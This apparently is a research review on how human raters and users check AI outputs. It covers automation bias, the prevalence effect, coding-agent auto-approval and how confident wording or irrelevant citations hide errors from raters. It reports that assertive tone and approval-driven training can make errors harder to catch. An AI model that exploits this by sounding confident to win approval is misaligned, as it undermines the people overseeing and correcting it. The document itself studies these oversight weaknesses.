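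Even people who favour an algorithm can rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had based its advice on estimates from 314 people, and told others that the advice came from one person in that group. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34% and the single person's advice 24%. According to the researchers, the right weights were 100% and 50%, so participants underused the algorithm's advice by more.

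More recent reviews also find both tendencies. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and colleagues. People favoured AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and felt no need for a personal touch. Otherwise they avoided it, with a medium-sized effect (d = −0.50) according to the abstract that NYU posted. People also showed a stronger preference for AI in what they said than in what they did. On this account, raters should be fairly open to a model's code or image labels and harder on its replies to someone in distress. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, concludes that people may underuse good systems and rely too much on poor ones.

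### Judging text by its label

Raters judge a finished answer and don't have to bet on the model's next one. Antoniou (2025) tested a task much closer to this in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*. In the experiment, 349 people in the UK judged whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct, earning £0.50 for each accurate judgment. Some believed economists had written the answers, some believed AI chatbots had, and some had no information about the source. Everyone saw the same five answers, three of which were correct.

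Antoniou found no sign that people marked down answers labelled as AI, whether the questions had clear mathematical solutions or called for judgment. However, the study could have missed a modest discount. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou tested whether scores under the two labels differed by less than 1.5 "net votes", the number of answers a person judged correct minus the number judged wrong. Changing one verdict moves this score by two, so 1.5 net votes is three-quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Net votes also combine verdicts on correct and wrong answers, so they do not show whether a label changed how often people rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones.

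In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the US to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments were sound, and half contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same authorship label on every comment, or no label. People had written all the comments with AI help, regardless of the label.

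| Label | Trust in the commenter (out of 5) | Rated logic of fallacious comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Participants rated sound comments about the same under every label, but they were more lenient towards fallacious comments that they thought came from a person. Sound comments averaged 3.84, about 1.3 points higher than fallacious ones under the AI label and only about 0.5 points higher under the human label. In signal detection terms, the AI label went with better sensitivity. Although the trust ratings look like aversion to AI, aversion would have lowered ratings for sound and fallacious comments alike.

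People who saw one of the two labels that put the human first also spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28. Nahar and colleagues suggest that these labels encouraged quicker, shallower judgments. Half the comments were fallacious, which is probably more than most raters would see, and checking an argument's logic differs from checking its facts. Still, both experiments suggest that people who judge finished text do not reject much of it because a machine wrote it.

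### When the AI alone does better than the team

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI against each working alone. When the AI outperformed the people, the team did worse than the AI alone.

Wrongful rejection explains this almost by arithmetic. Someone who accepts every AI answer is exactly as accurate as the AI, so over-acceptance alone cannot push a team below it. The team falls behind only if it spoils more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. Let r be the AI's accuracy, u the under-acceptance rate, o the over-acceptance rate and g the share of rejected wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones. If every right answer that the person rejects ends up wrong, the team does worse than the AI when

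r·u > (1 − r)·(1 − o)·g

The rater in the first section's example rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, that rater spoils 45 correct answers in 1,000 and catches 60 errors, so the team is right more often than the AI alone if the rater can repair more than three-quarters of those errors. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same rater spoils 49 correct answers and catches only 12 errors. Even if the rater repairs all 12, the team is right 94.3% of the time, below the AI's 98%.

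The rater in this example has no growing dislike of machines and makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate throughout. Vaccaro and colleagues' result therefore implies wrongful rejections, but it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The same result could occur if people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones or were reluctant to take advice from anyone, and Berger and colleagues found both. To show aversion, an experimenter would have to label the same advice as human and find that people rejected it less often.

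### Which rating formats a discount affects

If raters do discount machine text, the effect depends on what they have to decide. Suppose an answer has quality q, but the rater marks it down by an amount b because a machine wrote it. When the rater compares two machine answers, the discount cancels:

(q₁ − b) − (q₂ − b) = q₁ − q₂

If a rater's aversion to machine answers leads them to discount two model answers equally, it doesn't change which one they prefer. It can change their preference if the discounts differ. A rater might mark down the answer that sounds more machine-made, or recognise the style of a model whose errors they have caught before. The same bias can affect comparisons between a model's answer and a human-written one whenever the rater can tell which is which.

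When raters grade answers on an absolute scale, a discount for machine authorship makes them reject some answers that deserve to pass. If the pass mark is t and the rater takes off b, they accept a machine answer only when its quality q is at least t + b, so they wrongly reject answers whose quality lies between t and t + b. For example, a rater whose pass mark is 3.5 out of 5 but who takes off 0.3 for machine authorship would fail a sound answer worth 3.7. The discount also makes raters less likely to accept bad answers, because it raises their threshold without changing how well they tell good answers from bad.

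In the correction format, a rater who doubts the model has a reason to keep looking for something to change. The forecasting studies suggest that even people who choose to rely on a model will alter its answers when they can. A small edit to a forecast may do little damage, but changing a correct label can make it wrong.

Developers sometimes mix human-written answers with a model's, for instance to compare the model with experts. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that source labels would bias such a test mainly by making raters lenient towards errors in the human answers. Hiding the labels should help, since participants judged unlabelled fallacies about as strictly as those labelled as AI-written.

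## Why checking weakens when errors become rare

As a model improves, its raters have fewer errors to catch, and they may also catch a smaller share of them. People tend to check a machine less when it is reliable. They also tend to overlook rare things they are looking for, such as a weapon in a suitcase, even when they have no machine to rely on.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. A rater who approves a false answer because the model gave it commits an error of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an annotator in a pipeline like SAM 3's might inspect the cats that the model has outlined and overlook one that it missed.

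A complacent person monitors a machine too little because they expect it to work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that this happens when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the machine for their attention. A rater who only has to read one answer should therefore be less prone to complacency than one who must also look up sources, write a justification and meet an hourly quota.

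Experiments disagree about how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on tasks unlike their usual work, and three tested experts on tasks from their own jobs but found much weaker evidence. (These add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.) All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field.

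Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no reason to review the AI's advice properly, but their comparison can't separate the effects of motivation, expertise and task difficulty. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present fact. People depend more on an AI when they have more variables to weigh, and when tired they may look only at what it has highlighted.

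Raters vary in all these ways. A doctor checking medical answers in their own specialty resembles the experts in the survey, while someone paid per item to judge unfamiliar topics resembles the online workers. But experts are not necessarily better raters overall, because they may use good advice too little, as the security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study did.

### The prevalence effect

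People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

A rater checking a model's answers is also searching for a target, in this case a wrong answer. Missing a wrong answer is over-acceptance, and a false alarm, where the rater marks a correct answer as wrong, is under-acceptance.

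In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed 16 licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long. The drivers said whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road, and then learned whether they were right. In one session half the clips contained a hazard, and in another 4% did.

The drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. Their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The criterion c rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while sensitivity hardly changed (d′ went from 2.31 to 2.53, a difference that could be due to chance). The drivers could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic, but they needed more evidence before they reported one.

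This shift can be sensible. At a hazard rate of 4%, the drivers' error rates imply about 16 missed hazards and 13 false alarms in 1,000 clips. With the error rates from the other session, they would have missed 7 hazards but raised 83 false alarms. The shift therefore reduced the total harm from errors unless a miss is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm, which it might be for a rater who checks medical answers.

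*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The criterion shifted more when prevalence dropped further. Radiologists and security officers shifted about as much as novices, so expertise may protect raters less against rarity than against automation bias. The average shift is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

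People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that they look at fewer objects per image and decide sooner that there is nothing to find. A rater who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty answers might likewise stop opening the sources behind each one.

Raters may miss a rare kind of error even when other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, but the gap is large. Raters who often catch arithmetic slips could still miss an invented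 court case if they have rarely seen one.

Raters are more likely to miss each error when errors are rare, but a large enough improvement in the model still leaves fewer errors in the training data. The rater in the earlier example accepted 40 wrong answers per 1,000 from a model that was right 90% of the time. A model that is right 98% of the time gives only 20 wrong answers per 1,000, so even a rater who accepted all of them would pass on half as many errors.

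### Whether the effect needs feedback

In many prevalence experiments, participants learned after each trial whether they were right. Raters seldom get such feedback, so Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated their study with new participants who received less of it.

| Feedback | Missed, hazards in 50% of clips | Missed, hazards in 4% of clips | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
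| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback on individual clips, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial enlarged the criterion shift by almost one standard deviation. They suggest that people learn how rare the targets are when they are constantly told there was nothing to find.

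In some tasks, people who get no feedback instead flag more borderline cases as the thing they are looking for becomes rarer. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to sort coloured patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. A rater who no longer finds serious errors might similarly start rejecting answers for small faults, which would increase under-acceptance.

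But raters who get no feedback may still miss more errors if they know that errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which are cancerous. The students got feedback only during practice, but they knew before each block of images what proportion were blasts. When that proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and they missed a smaller share when blasts were more common. The drivers, by contrast, knew only that hazards would be "relatively rare". Telling raters a model's exact error rate could therefore make them miss more of its errors, even though Lu and Yin's experiment suggests that doing so would stop them from judging the model by how often it agrees with them.

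The prevalence effect also appears in hospitals, where nobody immediately confirms whether each mammogram was read correctly. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, described in the trade-press article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. So a lack of immediate feedback probably weakens the effect in rating work without reliably removing it.

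Warnings do not seem to help. In another experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of their 32 participants about the effect and urged them to look for the rare hazards. Participants missed 36.6% of hazards when prevalence was 10% and 56.9% when it was 1%, and the warning made no clear difference. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, with only five hazards in the 1% session and 16 people per group.

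*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task to help people detect rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that raised detection was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and giving feedback only during those bursts. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it changed people's criterion rather than their sensitivity.

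### A field experiment on a labelling platform

Epping and colleagues tested a similar remedy on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images to compete for small cash prizes. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts.

Two-thirds of the images represented the unlabelled ones that a platform needs labelled. Participants received no feedback on these images, 20% of which were blasts in every group. The other third were gold-standard items, on which the platform gives feedback because it already has their correct labels. Performance on the gold-standard items decided the prizes.

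The researchers made blasts 20% of the gold-standard items for some groups and 50% for others. They also had some people answer yes or no and others use a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast.

When 20% of the gold-standard feedback items were blasts, participants missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the normal cells. When half were blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The mix of feedback items therefore changed how people labelled the other images. Part of this change may have come from seeing more blasts rather than from the feedback itself, because blasts made up about 30% of all the images participants saw with balanced feedback, compared with 20% otherwise.

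#### Combining several people's answers

Platforms often collect several labels per image and go with the majority. This works poorly when most people miss the target. If three people each catch an error with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, a majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people vote independently and each has a 0.8 probability of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.90, which is better than one person alone. If each person's probability is 0.4, the majority does worse than one person, at 0.35. In the experiment with students, adding more votes raised the miss rate when only 10% of the cells were blasts.

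For the DiagnosUs data, Epping and colleagues combined nine answers per image. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Averaged probabilities missed far fewer, because they keep information about how unsure each person was, which is lost in a vote. If two people put the chance of a blast at 45% and a third puts it at 90%, the average is 60%, but a vote would go two to one against a blast.

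#### Correcting the probabilities

The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities, which means adjusting them to match how often the cells really were blasts. They used the formula

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. Changing α makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and changing β moves them all up or down. The researchers chose both values to fit the gold-standard items, whose true labels they knew.

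When 20% of the gold-standard items were blasts, applying the correction to each person separately raised the individual miss rate to about 58% and lowered the false alarm rate to about 3%. One likely reason is that there was too little data on each person. Someone who labelled the minimum of 200 images saw only about 67 gold-standard items, of which about 13 were blasts.

The averages of these corrected answers were still too low. In one example dataset, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Epping and colleagues therefore applied the formula again, this time to the averages. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 1.7, an average of 36% becomes about 75%. The second correction raised the averages of many blast images above the 50% line. The combined labels then missed only about 9% of the blasts, and the false alarm rate stayed around 3%.

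The main effect of balanced feedback is fewer misses but more false alarms. Correcting the averages removed most of the misses and added few false alarms, which suggests that the participants' answers contained more information than a simple cut-off at 50% captured. A platform can apply this correction after raters finish, without changing how they judge, but it needs answers given as probabilities and a set of items with known answers.

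#### Models trained on the labels

Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true labels on new images. The models' errors largely followed those in their training data. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts, compared with 28% for the labels themselves. In that condition, models trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest.

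The models' probabilities were less well calibrated than their training labels, whichever labels the researchers used. A developer who corrects the labels may therefore also have to correct the model's output.

The experiment used a single yes-or-no task, and participants chose whether to enter the contests. They labelled every image from scratch instead of checking a model's proposals. The results are therefore good evidence about rarity but not about automation bias, which could add to the misses when people check a model's work. The experiment also did not follow the same people over rounds in which errors became steadily rarer.

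A developer could copy the method by mixing known wrong answers into raters' queues and giving feedback on them. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of test items in which errors are as common as in the real work, because raters' performance on a balanced set would not show how they do on ordinary items.

### Approving the actions of a coding agent

Software companies can observe how people's checking changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can take actions such as editing files and running programs. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically.

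People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The rise was gradual. Interruptions also became more frequent. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

One interpretation is that people stop checking each action after seeing many successes, as research on complacency would predict. Overlooking failures could then raise their trust further. The increase in interruptions is compatible with this interpretation. Users who approve actions one at a time can refuse a bad one, but users who turn on automatic approval can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Interruptions would therefore become more frequent even if people caught fewer mistakes.

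Anthropic, which sells the tool, favours the view that experienced users choose better what to check, letting routine steps pass, watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something needs redirecting. This approach suits software because a user can run the finished program to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that users' checking may change more slowly or differently where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

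Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this view, because many interruptions had little to do with catching an error. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Of these, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had received enough help to continue by themselves.

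Anthropic's own staff saw the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks double between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions may have fallen because a better agent needs less correction, but staff may also have trusted it more and looked less closely.

The data can't settle the question, because they don't include how many faulty actions users let through. They also give separate averages for approval and interruption, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt most. Users who stay for 750 sessions probably liked the tool from the start, and some who found it unreliable will have left. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users start with manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting they prefer.

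### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

One proposed remedy for automation bias is cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think for themselves before they can rely on the AI. In a common version, they must commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from several studies that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it first, and that those who form a view beforehand tend to use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. Their survey doesn't report the size of either effect.

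Answering first takes raters more time because they must do the whole task themselves before they check the model's version. They may also cling to a wrong first answer. The people in Berger and colleagues' data had already formed an opinion when they saw the advice. When the advice contradicted that opinion, they resisted 80% of the bad advice but also 66% of the good. These figures do not show how much of the resistance came from answering first, because there was no comparison group that saw the advice first.

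Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy without the model's help, makes mistakes unrelated to the model's, and responds to disagreement as the people in Berger and colleagues' data did. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 questions.

| | Model 90% correct | Model 98% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the rater's first answer contradicts | 180 | 196 |
| Right answers that the rater rejects | 119 | 129 |
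| Wrong answers that the rater's first answer contradicts | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong answers that the rater rejects | 64 | 13 |

The rater rejects about two right answers for every error caught with the weaker model, and about ten with the better one. The remedy therefore becomes less efficient as errors become rarer, which is also when automation bias is likely to be strongest. A developer could reduce the number of right answers lost by sending disagreements to a second rater instead of rejecting those answers outright, but with the better model the second rater would have to re-examine 212 questions to find 16 errors.

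Having raters answer before they see the model's answer doesn't reveal an error when both make the same mistake. In the example, this happens with 20 of the weaker model's 100 wrong answers and 4 of the better model's 20. The rater may even become more confident, because the model's answer matches their own. The method is also less practical for long tasks. A rater can easily identify a cell or a traffic sign before seeing the model's label, but few developers would pay raters to write a legal memo before judging the model's.

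## How confident wording changes what raters believe

Raters can rarely check every claim in an answer, so they have to choose which ones to doubt. They can use how confident the answer sounds as a clue, but this helps only if the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right. Training on raters' approval can weaken that connection.

### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 predictions a 70% chance, about 70 come true.

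Three levels of confidence in a chatbot's answer can be compared with the truth. The model computes an internal probability for the answer, which users normally don't see. The answer's wording conveys some degree of certainty, from "it is definitely" to "I'm not sure, but". The rater then forms a belief about how likely the answer is to be right. A model with well-calibrated internal probabilities can still mislead raters if it words every answer the same way.

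Researchers usually measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |conf_m − acc_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, conf_m is the average confidence for answers in the bin, and acc_m is the share of those answers that are correct. The table shows the calculation for an invented rater who judged 100 answers.

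| Rater's belief that the answer is right | Answers | Average belief | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.02 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.03 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **76%** | **61%** | | **0.15** |

This rater is overconfident in every bin, but underconfidence would raise the ECE too, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap.

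A rater can have a low ECE and still be unable to spot wrong answers. If the rater had put every answer at 61%, the ECE would be zero, but the ratings wouldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like d′, the AUC measures sensitivity. For the rater in the table, it is about 0.62 if ratings within a bin are treated as equal and ties count as half.

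### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal probabilities with people's estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. Each of 301 participants judged answers to 40 questions after reading a model's explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of internal probabilities, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

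Some participants saw the models' default explanations. Others saw explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to word as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of the models' internal probability. The researchers then simulated a more honest model by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the internal probability.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
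|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People's belief, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People's belief, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People's belief, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People's belief, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

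With the default wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by believing the models too readily. Matching the wording to the models' confidence closed about one-third to two-thirds of the gap between people and models in AUC, which measures how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

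The simulation probably exaggerates this improvement, because the researchers picked the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.65 and the ECE averaged 0.20 across all the cut-offs they tried, both still better than with the default wording.

Participants also believed long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence. The extra text did not help them find the errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. If each new model writes longer answers than the last, raters may believe it more even if it is no more accurate.

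Participants could use wording that matched the model's confidence to judge when to doubt an answer, but not to work out the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Their accuracy did not improve with matched wording. Matched wording may therefore help raters who accept or reject answers more than it helps those who must write a correction.

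The model's own uncertainty also limits what better wording can achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that when models' confidence is used to separate correct from incorrect answers to factual questions, the AUC is typically between 0.70 and 0.85. A rater who adopted the model's confidence exactly would still rank the wrong answer above the right one in 15% to 30% of pairs containing one of each. For the same reason, withholding doubtful answers also removes many correct ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

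### Errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) ran an early test of how tone affects paid raters. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Raters marked the errors in each text and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

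| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: raters | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

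Assertive texts contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but raters reported errors in them less than a third as often. Even if every reported error was real, raters caught at most about 57% of the faulty cautious texts and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. These figures are approximate because the researchers checked only a sample. Raters also reported repetition in only 1.2% of assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Tone had no clear effect on how often raters reported contradictions, irrelevant material or bad formatting.

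Raters reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, although the complex texts had fewer, so complex language did not hide errors the way confident wording did.

Part of the effect of tone seems to come from raters needing less evidence to reject a text that already sounds doubtful. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without a special instruction, although the researchers found fewer. But cautious texts also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which may have made their errors easier to find.

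### Uncertainty phrases and citations

People seem to treat an answer as confident when it includes no expression of confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the openings of an AI assistant's answers to difficult questions about capital cities. Participants chose whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and about as often when it stated an answer without expressing any confidence. When it sounded unsure, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

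Mild hedges may have less effect than strong ones. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), medium- and high-confidence replies both changed people's beliefs more than low-confidence replies did, and participants felt that medium and high confidence had influenced them about equally. But Steyvers and colleagues found that "somewhat sure" lowered people's belief compared with "sure", so the effect may depend on the task or the exact words.

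Citations can make an answer more convincing even when they have nothing to do with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers. Some answers came with one or five citations. For some participants, these citations were taken at random from other people's questions. Random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

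Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one during the experiment. Overall, participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Checking only meant moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. People who checked tended to trust the answer less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they saw.

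*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers and increased their reliance on correct ones. Junk sources or broken links would presumably not have this effect. A developer who wants raters to benefit from citations should probably make opening them part of the task.

Ordinary chatbot answers often refer to authorities without linking to them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the detected appeals in a small sample were genuine. Expressions of uncertainty made little difference to what users did next. When an answer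 expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation and about 4% more likely to object, in each case relative to simply accepting the answer. Users may also have checked answers elsewhere, which the transcripts would not show.

### Learning to discount an overconfident model

Raters who work with a model for a long time might learn that it sounds too sure. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 trials. In each trial, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour of moving dots was more numerous, along with its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right and then learned whether it was. The colours were equally numerous, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

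For one group, the AI was systematically overconfident. These participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials. By the last ten, they had learned to treat a moderately high confidence percentage as a sign that the answer might be wrong, and they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation of the same form as the one Epping and colleagues used to correct raters' probabilities:

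ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the person's belief that the AI is right, b reflects general trust in the AI, and w reflects how much that belief depends on the stated confidence. At the start, the average values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, a person gives the AI an 83% chance of being right when it states 80% confidence, and a 41% chance when it states 20%.

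After each trial, the rater compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with v, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. If v was 0.83 and the AI was wrong, the difference is −0.83 and b falls. A rater who never learns the outcome has nothing to compare v with, so they can't learn this way.

Some relationships between an AI's stated confidence and its accuracy are hard to learn even with feedback. When the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, 44% of participants had still not adapted well by the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The experiment also made learning easier than it would be with a real model, because someone who used the stated confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

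Raters who have learned to discount one model's confidence could reject good answers from a better-calibrated successor. Zhou and colleagues found a lasting effect of this sort in a 50-round version of their game, with feedback after every round. In one group, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. The assistant's wording was trustworthy again in the last 30 rounds, but this group still scored lower than participants whose assistant was reliable throughout.

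### Raters' confidence in themselves

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. In every stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence first, so the researchers could see whether the AI's confidence on earlier questions had affected them.

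While people worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence (d = −0.42 for the change in the gap). Part of this shift remained after they stopped working with the AI (d = −0.30). For people who got no feedback on their answers, the gap was about as small in the last stage as when the AI was present. The gap narrowed less for those who got feedback, and by the last stage it was no longer clearly different from its starting size.

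Participants' accuracy, which averaged 64% without the AI, did not change. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than it was, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate participants were slightly more confident at the start (r = 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the later stages.

Confident wording could raise under-acceptance, where people keep a wrong answer even though the AI's is right. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with poorly calibrated self-confidence did this more often (r = 0.34). They were also somewhat less likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong (r = −0.23). Confident wording may therefore make raters believe the answer in front of them and also make them more willing to overrule the model when they disagree.

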